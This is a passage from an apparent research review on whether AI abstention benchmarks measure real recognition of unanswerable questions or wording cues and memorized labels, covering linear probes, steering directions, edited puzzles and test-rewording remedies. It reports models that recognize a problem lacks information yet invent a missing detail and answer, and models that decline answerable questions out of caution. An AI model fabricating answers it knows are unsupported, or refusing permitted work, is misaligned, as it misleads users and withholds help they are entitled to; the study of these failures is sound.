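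Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation is often part of the right answer. For example, the true answer to a question that invites a superstition about broken mirrors is that nothing happens. A reference answer such as "I have no comment" also contains a negation, so the probe may be detecting some abstentions. The cue is still a problem because a model that prefers negative answers would look more truthful than it is.

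Other honesty tests have far stronger cues. HaluEval QA pairs accurate answers with hallucinated ones, which average 11.2 words compared with 2.3 for the accurate answers. The six features separate the two with an AUC of 0.973. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval QA and so has the same cue in those items. Any collection that reuses older abstention datasets also reuses their cues.

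### Pruning as a remedy

Namjoo and colleagues tried to repair TruthfulQA by removing the pairs that contribute most to the cues. Their procedure fits the six-feature probe to all 790 pairs and gives each pair a score,

*b* = Σ |β<sub>f</sub>| × |Δ<sub>f</sub>|

where β<sub>f</sub> is the weight the probe puts on feature *f* and Δ<sub>f</sub> is the difference between the pair's two answers on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair leans the same way as the dataset as a whole. For example, a pair whose true answer has more negations than its false one adds to the score, while a pair with the opposite pattern doesn't.

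The procedure removes the pair with the highest score, refits the probe and repeats until the AUC is no higher than 0.53. It then puts back any pair that can return without raising the AUC above that limit. Removing pairs in a fixed order, without refitting, never got the AUC below 0.58. On the final set of 476 pairs, the probe's accuracy is 52.2% and its AUC is 0.528, barely distinguishable from chance.

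Pruning mostly preserved the ranking of 14 open models. Their order on the 476 pairs had a correlation of 0.915 with their order on the full test, where 1 would mean an identical order. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set. If some models had relied on the cues much more than others, their positions should have changed more. But every score could drop without changing the ranking, so this doesn't show that cues had no effect on scores. The models were also fairly small and older.

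Pruning changed the mix of topics. The pruned test keeps 78 of the 100 general misconceptions and all 9 subjective questions, but only 6 of the 22 questions about superstitions and 1 of the 10 about politics. The right answer to a question about a superstition is usually that nothing happens, so pruning removed many questions where the negation was part of the content.

A low score on six features also doesn't rule out other cues. Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained on the answer options alone scored 87% on the common-sense test HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset selected to reduce such shortcuts. Nobody seems to have published the same check for the 476 pairs.

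Pruning does nothing about memorization, as Namjoo and colleagues note. The remaining pairs are still public, with the same wording and labels, so a model that had memorized the full test would also have memorized the pruned one. Fresh questions would help with memorization, although new test generators can introduce their own cues.

### A leak can teach cues that work on unseen items

Wording cues and contamination are connected because a model has to learn somewhere whether a cue suggests that a question is answerable or unanswerable. Some cues are common knowledge, such as the vagueness of a half-finished question. Others exist only in one dataset, and a leak of that dataset is an obvious way to learn them. The model could then do better even on items that didn't leak, as long as they come from the same source.

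The probes needed few labelled examples to do this. In Know2Guess, 120 questions were enough to rank the other 1,080 almost perfectly. Chandak and colleagues' experiment amounts to leaking half of a test, and their classifier scored 83% on the other half without memorizing any of those items or seeing any questions.

Namjoo and colleagues tested what happens when a cue learned this way is reversed. They wrote 131 new questions about misconceptions, with false answers that were long, hedged and full of negations and true answers that were short and direct. They trained classifiers on TruthfulQA's answers, using the internal representations of nine language models. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier trained on the full test picked the true answer on only 26.7% of the new questions, far worse than guessing. Training on the pruned test raised this to 45.0%. The improvement was statistically significant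 for five of the nine models, and pruning made no significant difference on ordinary factual questions. Training on a random subset of the same size didn't help Llama-3.2-3B, so its improvement depended on which pairs were removed.

These were small classifiers on top of unchanged models. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a whole language model, Olmo 3, on half the items from several reasoning and coding tests, with worked answers. None of the tests involved abstention, so this evidence is indirect. On the reasoning test MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves. On the other tests, the unseen half gained less than the seen half, with 6.5 points versus 11.5 on ZebraLogic and 9 versus 17 on the coding test MBPP.

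The gains mostly didn't carry over to related tests. The comparison is weak for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related test, close to the 24% expected from guessing, and the test may have been too hard for any improvement to show. Training on texts about similar topics barely changed the MuSR score, so the model had learned something more specific than the subject matter. It could have been the format, a method that suits this kind of problem, or a surface cue, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

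Abstention learned from one dataset can also fail to carry over to other data. This happened to a T5 model in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, which had learned only to detect a change of subject. Training on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions fixed the problem, so one dataset's labels can also teach a more general skill.

An auditor who compares leaked items with unleaked items from the same test will miss any gain that spreads to both. In the MuSR experiment, that comparison would have shown almost no effect, even though the leak raised the whole score by about 20 points. Holding back half of an abstention test can therefore reveal memorized labels, but detecting cues learned from the leaked half requires items constructed in a different way.

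## Do models carry a general internal signal that a question has no answer?

Memorized labels would not help a model recognize a new unanswerable question. But if the model can judge whether a question is answerable, it should process new unanswerable questions differently from answerable ones, even if its responses don't show it. Researchers look for this difference in the model's *activations*, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Their studies provide direct evidence about unanswerable questions, but none was designed to test for leaked labels.

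A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. It can use the same formula as the shallow text probes, with activations instead of word counts as inputs, and it leaves the model unchanged. If it works on questions it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the label in an easily readable form. Braun warns that a probe's accuracy means little without a control, such as a probe trained on random labels or a classifier that sees only the text. Accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers test that by changing the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes, which is called *steering*.

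### From a probe to a direction

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) trained probes on three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. They used SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several paragraphs. They trained each probe on 800 examples to read the last layer as the model produced the first token of its response.

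The probes' F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions ranged from 75.5 to 90.4 under an ordinary prompt. The Natural Questions results are weaker evidence than those from the other two tests, because 69% of its test items were unanswerable and flagging every question would have scored about 82. On MuSiQue, where flagging every question would score 57, a probe on Flan-UL2 scored 78.3. The model's own responses scored 6.8, which rose to 67.3 when the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable. The probe's score stayed at 78.3, so the hint changed how the model used the information without changing how much of it a probe could detect.

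Slobodkin and colleagues also removed the information in Flan-UL2's activations on SQuAD 2.0 that a linear probe could use. The model's F1 for detecting unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, while its exact-match score on answerable questions fell only from 87.1 to 82.0. The model had therefore been using some of that information.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on the same three datasets and on RepLiQA, whose questions are about documents that can't be found on the web. Instead of training a classifier, they subtracted one average from another:

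*v* = (mean activations on unanswerable questions) − (mean activations on answerable questions)

The result is a *direction*, and a new question's score is how far its activations lie along it. They computed a direction for every layer and several token positions, then kept the one that most increased the model's probability of beginning its response with "unanswerable". The chosen layers were near the middle of both models.

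The table gives Llama 3's results as F1 averaged over answerable and unanswerable questions, so guessing would score about 50.

| Direction taken from | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.7 | 91.5 | 77.4 | 77.0 |
| RepLiQA | 81.4 | 96.4 | 77.8 | 75.3 |
| Natural Questions | 81.7 | 92.3 | 78.6 | 77.1 |
| MuSiQue | 82.5 | 90.8 | 77.0 | 77.1 |

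The scores vary little with the dataset used to find the direction, but they depend on resetting the cut-off with labelled examples from the new dataset. With its original cut-off, the SQuAD 2.0 direction scored only 48.6 on MuSiQue because it also flagged most of the answerable questions as unanswerable.

When Lavi and colleagues pushed the two models strongly along the direction, the models abstained on an average of 96.8% of unanswerable questions, compared with 19.4% when pushed the other way. But adding the direction also made them abstain on 95.2% of answerable questions, so it made them more cautious overall without making them better at telling which questions had answers. The increase in abstention is also unsurprising, since the researchers had chosen the direction for its ability to produce the word "unanswerable".

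### Could memorized labels explain the transfer?

Memorized labels could explain transfer between datasets, but not easily. Researchers read the direction just before the model responds to a prompt with instructions to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacks the answer. The direction could therefore represent a decision to abstain, however the model reached it. If a model had memorized the labels of two datasets, both sets of labels might lead to the same decision, and a direction from one dataset would then transfer to the other.

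RepLiQA is the best check on this because Llama 3 came out before RepLiQA and can't have memorized its labels. The SQuAD 2.0 direction, with its original cut-off, flagged 90.5% of RepLiQA's unanswerable questions and 7.1% of the answerable ones. Under the same prompt, the model abstained on 41.9% of the unanswerable questions. So the activations separated unanswerable from answerable questions better than the model's responses did, even though the model had never seen the labels.

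Lavi and colleagues' error analysis supports the same conclusion. They examined 100 questions on which the direction's prediction differed from the label and judged the label wrong in 26 cases. For example, a question about where in the body the ileum is was labeled "unanswerable", although the passage describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine. Such disagreements are evidence against memorization of those labels, but not of the labels on other items.

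Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, provide another check with items they generated themselves, including equations with a variable whose value is never given. A probe trained on Gemma 2's activations for SQuAD 2.0 also did well on these equations, at least in a late layer. It did badly on a test of whether the model could know the age of a person named in a short text, where the answer depends on whether the person is famous.

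### Could wording explain it?

High accuracy on a single dataset is weaker evidence of a general signal. An informal experiment posted to a forum in 2026 used SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions are often philosophical or subjective. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached 97.4% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on answerable and on unanswerable questions. The model itself abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

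There are two problems with reading this as a model that knows a question has no answer and responds anyway. First, the wording of SelfAware's questions gives away many of the labels, so Wagner, who got similar probe results, doesn't treat them as clean evidence of an internal judgment. Second, the model also abstained on 27% of the answerable questions, slightly more often than on the unanswerable ones. Many of the answerable questions are trivia that a small model may not know, while a model can easily discuss a philosophical question without claiming to settle it. The model may therefore have abstained for reasons that have little to do with SelfAware's labels.

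On CREPE, where wording reveals much less, Wagner's probes and directions had AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.78, compared with 0.59 for word counts. The internal signal is real but much weaker than the SelfAware results suggest.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough check on wording. It tested six recent open models on six datasets, two of which consist of closely matched pairs. In SUM, a mathematics test, a small edit makes a problem unanswerable. In the paper's version of MuSiQue, the same question appears once with the necessary paragraphs and once with one of them replaced by a similar but useless paragraph. A word-count classifier scored 0.24 on SUM and 0.48 on MuSiQue, no better than guessing, while the probes did far better. The SUM score probably fell below chance because the classifier had trained on near-identical problems with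 the opposite label. This pairing could also hide weak cues.

Kamiński and colleagues also found that transfer alone doesn't rule out surface cues. A word-count classifier trained on either SelfAware or KUQ scored 0.89 to 0.91 on the other, because the builders of both datasets took the answerable questions from trivia collections and wrote the unanswerable ones separately. The transfer between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue (0.77 to 0.90) is more convincing, since word counts don't distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions in MuSiQue.

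Wording can also distort a direction used for steering. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared directions derived from unrelated collections of answerable and unanswerable questions with directions derived from pairs that share a template, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel. Directions from the matched pairs changed abstention more at every strength they tried, but the test questions were matched pairs of the same kind, which favoured those directions.

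### One signal or several?

There is good evidence for a shared signal among questions that are unanswerable for the same reason. Kamiński and colleagues' probes transferred between two mathematics tests with missing or faulty information (0.77 to 0.97) and between the two reading tests. But probes trained on SelfAware, though nearly perfect on SelfAware itself, scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM.

This could mean that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "the problem leaves something out", or that the SelfAware probes had learned mainly wording. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict, transfer to SUM rose to 0.77–0.80 in three of the six models but stayed at 0.53–0.63 in the others. They consider the question unresolved. Lavi and colleagues' directions from reading tests scored 71 to 79 on SelfAware after a new cut-off, but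 only 59 to 62 on CREPE's false premises.

Conversations are even harder for the probes. Kamiński and colleagues revealed the details of a task over several turns and tested whether the probes could detect when the model had enough information. In three of four models, probes trained on single questions scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in the middle and late layers, where they normally work best. A signal that detects missing paragraphs and quantities may therefore fail to detect that a user hasn't yet given all the necessary information.

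### Recognizing the problem and answering anyway

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before responding. The prompt told them not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models abstained on only 16.9% to 54.2% of 284 unanswerable SUM problems. In some failures, the model made up a missing detail and gave an answer. In others, it kept reasoning until it ran out of space, sometimes after writing that the problem lacked information.

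Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at several points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of space, it could abstain correctly at one of these points, though the repeated interruptions gave it several chances to do so. It could often explain what was wrong, but the researchers gave away the main part of the answer by stating in their request for an explanation that the problem was unanswerable.

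Their probes avoid these objections. The probes' accuracy rose as the models reasoned and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. A memorized label should be available as soon as a model has read the problem, so the gradual rise is consistent with the models working out what is missing. The probes may partly have detected doubts the models had written down, but those doubts came from the models' reasoning. The five models were also released before SUM, so they can't have memorized its labels, and Kamiński and colleagues' word-count classifier failed on the same dataset. The result is therefore the closest available to a test that controls for both wording and exposure.

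Liu and colleagues then used the probe to decide when to intervene. If it indicated that a problem was unanswerable, they inserted a firm instruction to stop guessing and could end the reasoning early. The weakest model's abstention rate rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, and its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one point. The model had the information to abstain much more often than it did without the intervention.

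Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, suggest that models don't act on the signal because it isn't connected to the mechanism that safety training uses for refusals. They wrote mathematics and programming problems that break a formal rule, such as dividing by zero, and matched them with valid ones. In 11 models, a single direction separated the two with an average AUC of 0.939. This direction was almost perpendicular to the one for refusing harmful requests, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The high AUC may partly reflect wording, because a zero after a division sign is a cue in the text as well as a valid reason to object.

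Itai and colleagues found more overlap than Du and Hu. Steering Qwen3-4B along the direction for one cause of abstention, such as ambiguity, also affected the others, including refusals of harmful requests. The two papers measure different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Du and Hu first removed the main patterns that answerable problems share, and without that step their average similarity was 0.240.

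### What a score can hide

A model that can tell which questions are unanswerable may still rarely abstain, because the prompt never mentions abstention or because its training favours giving an answer. An internal signal of unanswerability can also be hard to use. When Kamiński and colleagues made four models abstain whenever a probe flagged a question as unanswerable, the models did better than with no intervention but worse than with a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary. In two of the models, the probe's cut-off was so badly placed for new kinds of question that it flagged nearly every mathematics problem and no SQuAD 2.0 question.

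A high abstention rate doesn't show that the model used the signal either. Steering produced rates above 95% on both answerable and unanswerable questions, and a memorized label could raise the rate on published items even if the model also had a working signal. Researchers could test whether a probe can distinguish memory from judgment by deliberately leaking half of a test's labels to a model and measuring the direction's score on each half. None of these studies tried this. If abstention rose on the leaked half but the score didn't, the model would have abstained from memory without using the signal. If both rose, the probe would be mistaking a memorized label for a judgment.

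## What happens when an edit changes whether a question can be answered?

A small edit can make an answerable question unanswerable, or the reverse. Such a *label-flipping rewrite* changes the correct response but little of the wording, so a model that responds only to the familiar wording will get one version wrong.

Removing a necessary fact from an answerable question can expose a memorized answer, while adding the missing fact to an unanswerable question can expose a memorized unanswerability label. Almost all published experiments start from answerable questions, so they provide evidence about memorized answers and methods, which is a related but different problem.

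*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), which introduced the SUM problems, lists five ways to make a mathematics problem unanswerable: deleting a necessary fact, making one ambiguous, adding an unrealistic condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, and deleting the question itself. Some of these edits look like mistakes. If a problem gives the price of pears and asks for the price of apples, a helpful reader might assume "apples" was a mistake and answer for pears.

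### Two cars that never meet

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, built a Chinese test called RoR-Bench from well-known puzzles and school problems. In one, two cars leave cities 300 km apart at the same time and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The question is how many hours they take to meet. After *t* hours the distance between them is 300 − 130*t* km, which reaches zero after about 2.3 hours.

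In the edited version, the cars drive away from each other. The distance between them is 300 + 130*t* km, which only grows, so the reference answer is that they will never meet. A model that applies the usual method without noticing the change will still answer 2.3 hours. "They will never meet" is a definite statement, but it also rejects the question's assumption that they will, so it is similar to the right response to a false-premise item.

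The English translation says the edited cars travel in "opposite directions", which is ambiguous because cars driving toward each other also travel in opposite directions. GPT-4.5's output included this objection. Yan and colleagues therefore wrote a version in which the eastern car drives east and the western car drives west. OpenAI's o1 still got it wrong.

Seventeen annotators collected the original puzzles from the web and edited them. Each edited version had to look as similar as possible to the original, require a completely different method and have only one reasonable answer. This produced 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images. Only 32 of the edited text problems have no solution, and most of the others have a new solution.

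In one problem, a boat that moves at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for 8 hours in a 3 km/h current. It covers 144 km, so the return trip at 12 km/h takes 12 hours. If the boat drifts downstream instead of sailing, it covers only 24 km and can return in 2 hours. o1 answered 12 hours to both versions. Its mistake on the second shows it following a familiar method, but both versions can be answered, so the mistake isn't evidence about abstention.

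Across 23 models from early 2025 or before, the average score fell from 73% on the original text problems to 21% on the edited ones. No model scored above 14% on the problems without a solution. The table gives five models' results in percent, and its last two columns show the effect of changes to the prompt.

| Model | Originals | All edited problems | No-solution problems | With an instruction to read literally | With the instruction and an example |
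|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 13.8 | 26.9 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 13.1 | 30.6 | 58.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 23.1 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 21.3 | 5.6 | 16.3 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 11.3 |

The models averaged about 7% on the no-solution problems, which implies an average of about 25% on the other edited problems. If the models failed only because they repeat familiar methods, their scores on both should be similar. They probably also tend to assume that every problem has a solution, although the no-solution edits may simply be harder to notice.

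The 52-point drop overstates how much small edits hurt performance in general, because Yan and colleagues chose original problems that leading models could already solve. They also didn't check whether the models had memorized those problems. A model could make the same mistake on a new problem about two cars because it had learned the method from thousands of similar ones. Removing RoR-Bench's source puzzles from the training data might therefore change little.

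### Were the models correcting a misprint?

Someone who sees a strange version of a famous puzzle may assume it contains a misprint and answer the question they think the writer intended. To test whether this explains the drop in scores on edited problems, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and to follow the literal wording. The average score on edited problems rose only from 21% to 26%, so correcting supposed misprints explains little of the overall drop.

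The instruction matters more for the problems without a solution, where it raised the average score from 7% to 14%, and GPT-4.5 reached 31%. The true effect could be larger, because telling a model that a problem is correct may make it less likely to conclude that the problem has no solution. Even with the instruction, every model failed on more than two thirds of these problems.

The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%. In one case of unnecessary abstention, the model declined to say whether a coin game was fair because the problem didn't define "fair".

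Adding a solved example of another no-solution problem raised the scores further, to 58% for GPT-4.5 but only 11% for DeepSeek-R1. Some of this gain may come from a greater tendency to call any problem unsolvable, since Yan and colleagues report the example's effect only on problems without a solution.

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) found that adding an unanswerable example to the prompt made 13 models decline answerable questions that they had previously answered, in 272 cases. In 76% of those cases, the model's earlier answer had been reasonably good, scoring at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives a reason to suspect that the models were declining out of caution.

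### When the right option disappears

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. This edit works on almost any multiple-choice question. A model that has memorized the original answer can't find it among the options, so it has to recognize that every other option is wrong. Choosing "None of the other answers" is a definite, correct answer rather than an abstention, but both require the model to reject tempting wrong answers.

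They tested 16 models on 13,346 questions from MMLU, which is public, and 950 from an unpublished Spanish university-entrance-level exam. With each exam in its original language, accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. These percentages are relative to the original accuracy, so a fall from 86% to 40% counts as a 53% loss.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, edited | Private exam, original | Private exam, edited |
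|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 77% | 65% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 93% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 89% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 77% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 68% | 10% |

Models lost half their accuracy on an exam that had never been public, so leaked test questions can explain only a small part of the MMLU loss. If the two exams were otherwise equivalent, contamination would account for about 7 of the 57 points. Of the 16 models, 15 lost more on MMLU. Excluding the exception, a weak model called Llama 2 7B, widens the gap to about 10 points. But the exams differ in subjects and difficulty, which could produce a gap of this size without any contamination.

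Sánchez Salido and colleagues use translation as a second test for contamination, reasoning that a model is less likely to have seen a translated question. Their averages show slightly larger losses on the translated versions, although they conclude that models lose more on the originals. The average loss on MMLU was 58.4% in Spanish translation and 56.9% in the original English. On the private exam it was 50.2% in English translation and 49.8% in the original Spanish. The translation results therefore don't support the contamination explanation.

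Much of the loss seems to come from models avoiding the new option, "none of the others", because some scored far below chance. Guessing among four options would get 25% right, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on the edited MMLU and the weakest model scored 3%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned from ordinary tests that this option is rarely correct. If so, the models are relying on a surface cue that lowers their scores.

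A tester can measure a model's bias against "none of the above" by also including the option in questions where it is wrong, as *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) does. A model with only this bias will avoid the option whether it is right or wrong, while one that has trouble ruling out wrong answers should sometimes choose it when the correct answer is present.

The same aversion could distort abstention scores. *When Not to Answer* (2024) turned 1,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems from UMWP into multiple-choice questions. One option combined "I don't know" with "none of the above". A model that avoided this option would get a low abstention rate even if it noticed that the problems were unanswerable.

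The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1-70B is evidently the reasoning-trained version of Llama 3.3 70B that abstained on only 46% of AbstentionBench's unanswerable items. A model can therefore be good at ruling out wrong options and still often fail to abstain when the prompt doesn't offer "none" as a choice.

### The cost of knowing a riddle by heart

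Fascendini and colleagues measured what each model had memorized, which neither of these experiments did. They gave each model the first 40% of each of their 30 riddles and asked it to continue word for word. All nine models could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", whose answer is an echo. In the edited version, the speaker has a mouth, ears and a body, and the answer is a person.

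On average, the models solved 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the edited ones, while people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the edited ones. This comparison with people, which RoR-Bench lacks, shows that the edits made the riddles easier for a reader who takes them literally. Of the models' wrong answers to edited riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick.

Starting from the average scores, the odds ratios of 1.43 and 0.76 mentioned earlier mean that a model that could recite one standard deviation more of a riddle would be expected to solve the original about 89% of the time instead of 85%, and the edited version about 44% of the time instead of 51%. Memorization therefore seems to explain only part of the 34-point difference between the two versions. This is also a correlation, and widely circulated riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways.

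A model that has memorized a riddle can still answer an edited version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at detecting when the memorized answers didn't apply. It answered 86% of the edited versions correctly, compared with 35% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These are also the most recent results of this kind. Nobody seems to have published a retest of RoR-Bench on models released in 2026. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) reused its edited text problems but tested models from the same period, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. RoR-Bench's scores of 14% or less on problems without a solution may therefore be far out of date.

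Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning, so it might still help newer models. In 2025, it made little difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 27% on RoR-Bench's edited text problems without extended reasoning and 25% with it.

All these findings concern models that keep using familiar answers and methods after they stop being correct. Doing so would lower an abstention score, whereas memorizing labels would raise it, so the findings neither confirm nor rule out label memorization.

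### The test that runs the other way

A tester could look for memorized labels by editing public unanswerable items so that they have answers, then counting how often a model still abstains. No published experiment seems to have done this. The radiology study comes closest, because it found models declining questions they could answer, but the cause was an example in the prompt, not leaked labels.

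The test would be easy to build for items with missing context, because the tester only has to add the missing fact. The added text should be new, since restoring the deleted sentences of a GSM8K-Abstain problem would recreate the original public problem. It would be better to write a new context with different numbers and leave the final question unchanged.

The question's topic also matters. If the owner in the prednisone example says that the dog weighs 12 kg, the answer is 60 mg. A model might still decline to answer out of caution about medical advice, and the tester could mistake the refusal for evidence of a memorized label. Questions about apples or train times avoid this problem.

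As with rewording, the tester would need a control set of unpublished unanswerable items, repaired in the same way. To use invented figures, suppose a model abstains on 12% of the repaired public items and 4% of the repaired unpublished ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, the extra 8 points are evidence that the model remembers labels from the public test. General caution or a surface cue shared by both sets would raise both rates.

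A difference of zero would be harder to interpret, because the model might have memorized the labels but use them only when the question's wording is exactly the same. To cover this case, the tester could leave the question untouched and change only the accompanying passage, which is possible for reading tests such as SQuAD 2.0.

No rewording can repair an item whose answer nobody knows. It becomes answerable only when somebody finds the answer.

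### When a discovery changes the label

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found by working with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero, had been open since 1859. According to Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*), the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had verified it.

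If someone proved the Riemann hypothesis, a test question asking whether it is true would become answerable without any change to its wording. "Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?", currently a false-premise question, would then have an ordinary answer.

Several abstention datasets include labels that a discovery could overturn. AbstentionBench defines an unknown answer as one that isn't documented and commonly agreed upon, so the correct label depends on the date. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) sorted 100 of SelfAware's unanswerable questions by type, and one group consisted of questions without a scientific consensus, such as how the universe began. BIG-Bench Known Unknowns includes unsolved problems.

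Nobody seems to have published a check of these datasets against the mathematical problems solved in 2026, so the number of labels that are now wrong is unknown. Outdated labels affect scores more on small tests. Known Unknowns has only about 23 unanswerable items, so one outdated label could change a model's abstention rate by more than 4 percentage points, while a few would hardly change a score on the whole of AbstentionBench.

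Some unanswerability labels will stay correct no matter what people discover. Du and Hu limited their 800 unanswerable mathematics questions to cases where a formal rule excludes an answer, such as finding a real number whose square is −4. They left out unknown real-world quantities and future values. But such a test can't measure whether a model knows the limits of human knowledge.

When a problem labeled unanswerable is later solved, the outdated label penalizes a model that knows about the solution and rewards one that has memorized the label. Solved problems can therefore help detect label memorization, but how to interpret the results depends on the model's *training cutoff*, the date when its training data ends.

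If a model's training cutoff is before November 2026 and it can't search the web, it should respond that the Riemann hypothesis is unproved as far as it knows. A model that had memorized a benchmark label would give the same response, so the discovery can't show whether the model memorized the label.

If the cutoff is after the proof, the model should report the proof. If it doesn't, a memorized label could be the cause, but a more likely cause is the scarcity of text about the proof. A model trained soon after the proof would have seen little about it compared with the more than 160 years of writing that describes the hypothesis as unproved. A stated cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model learned much about the final weeks before it.

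A tester could separate these explanations by comparing solved problems that appear in public abstention datasets with equally famous ones that don't. Outdated general knowledge should affect both groups about equally, while memorized labels should cause more abstention on the problems in the datasets. The Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, for which OpenAI released a solution in September 2026, is another candidate, but finding enough problems is difficult because few solved ones are famous enough to appear in a general test.

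Another approach is to put the news in the prompt, which would also work with older models. But a careful model might not accept the news, because people have announced many false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. The prompt would therefore need an instruction to treat the supplied text as true.

Dataset builders could reduce the problem by recording when they last checked each label. *UQ*, a public collection of 500 open questions for testing models, already marks questions with a status such as "Unsolved". If each label also had a date, a tester could compare that date with a model's training cutoff to see which items might be out of date.

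Updating the labels creates another, smaller problem. Abstaining on the Riemann question would be correct for a model trained in 2025 and wrong for one trained in 2027, so the two models would effectively take different tests. AbstentionBench's FreshQA labels already have this problem. To compare models with different cutoffs, a tester would have to remove every item whose answer changed between those cutoffs.

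## Do rewritten, regenerated or hidden tests solve the problem?

If a test's labels may have leaked, its builders can reword the public questions, generate new ones for each evaluation, or keep some questions secret. Each remedy prevents some kinds of memorization but not others.

| Remedy | Memory of the exact wording | Memory of the question's content | Cues learned from similar leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|
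| Rewording public items | Mostly blocked | Often survives | Survive unless the rewording removes them |
| Generating new items | Blocked | Blocked, except for any public questions the generator starts from | Survive if the generator produces the same cues |
| Hiding items | Blocked while the items stay secret | Blocked while the items stay secret | Survive if hidden and public items resemble each other |

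The evidence on rewording covers ordinary answers, not abstention. The two main studies of generated tests do measure abstention, but neither measures whether models had memorized labels from older tests.

### What survives rewording

Opoku and Banahene estimated that about three quarters of a leak's effect survived paraphrasing, but their estimate had a wide margin of error. Two larger experiments also suggest that much of the effect survives.

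In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) leaked half of GSM8K's test questions to three models, either in the original wording or in paraphrases that kept the numbers and the answer. They then asked every model each original question 50 times and compared its success rate on each question with a clean model's. Many questions were nearly impossible for the clean model, so they grouped the questions by difficulty and gave each group equal weight.

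The average difference from the clean model was 0.33 for Llama 2 7B after a leak of the original wording and 0.25 after a leak of paraphrases. It was 0.31 and 0.22 for a small Gemma 4 model, and 0.21 and 0.19 for Pythia-12B. Between 70% and 89% of the difference remained when the leaked wording didn't match the test's. These percentages may overstate the effect of memorization, because the average includes questions that never leaked, and further training changes a model's success rate on those too.

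Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, compared 20 ways of updating a test. They trained ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on five tests, including TruthfulQA and the reading test RepLiQA, and measured two things:

- **Resistance** is the share of updated questions on which a model's result, right or wrong, stays the same after it trains on the original test.
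- **Fidelity** is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result in the original and updated versions.

A good rewrite must resist contamination and still measure what the original test measured. Replacing a mathematics test with a history test would meet the first requirement, but the new test would measure something else. The table shows some results after mild contamination, in which the models saw the test once among 20,000 other examples.

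| Change to the questions | TruthfulQA fidelity | TruthfulQA resistance | RepLiQA fidelity | RepLiQA resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.794 | 1.000 | 0.709 |
| Synonyms | 0.922 | 0.794 | 0.964 | 0.773 |
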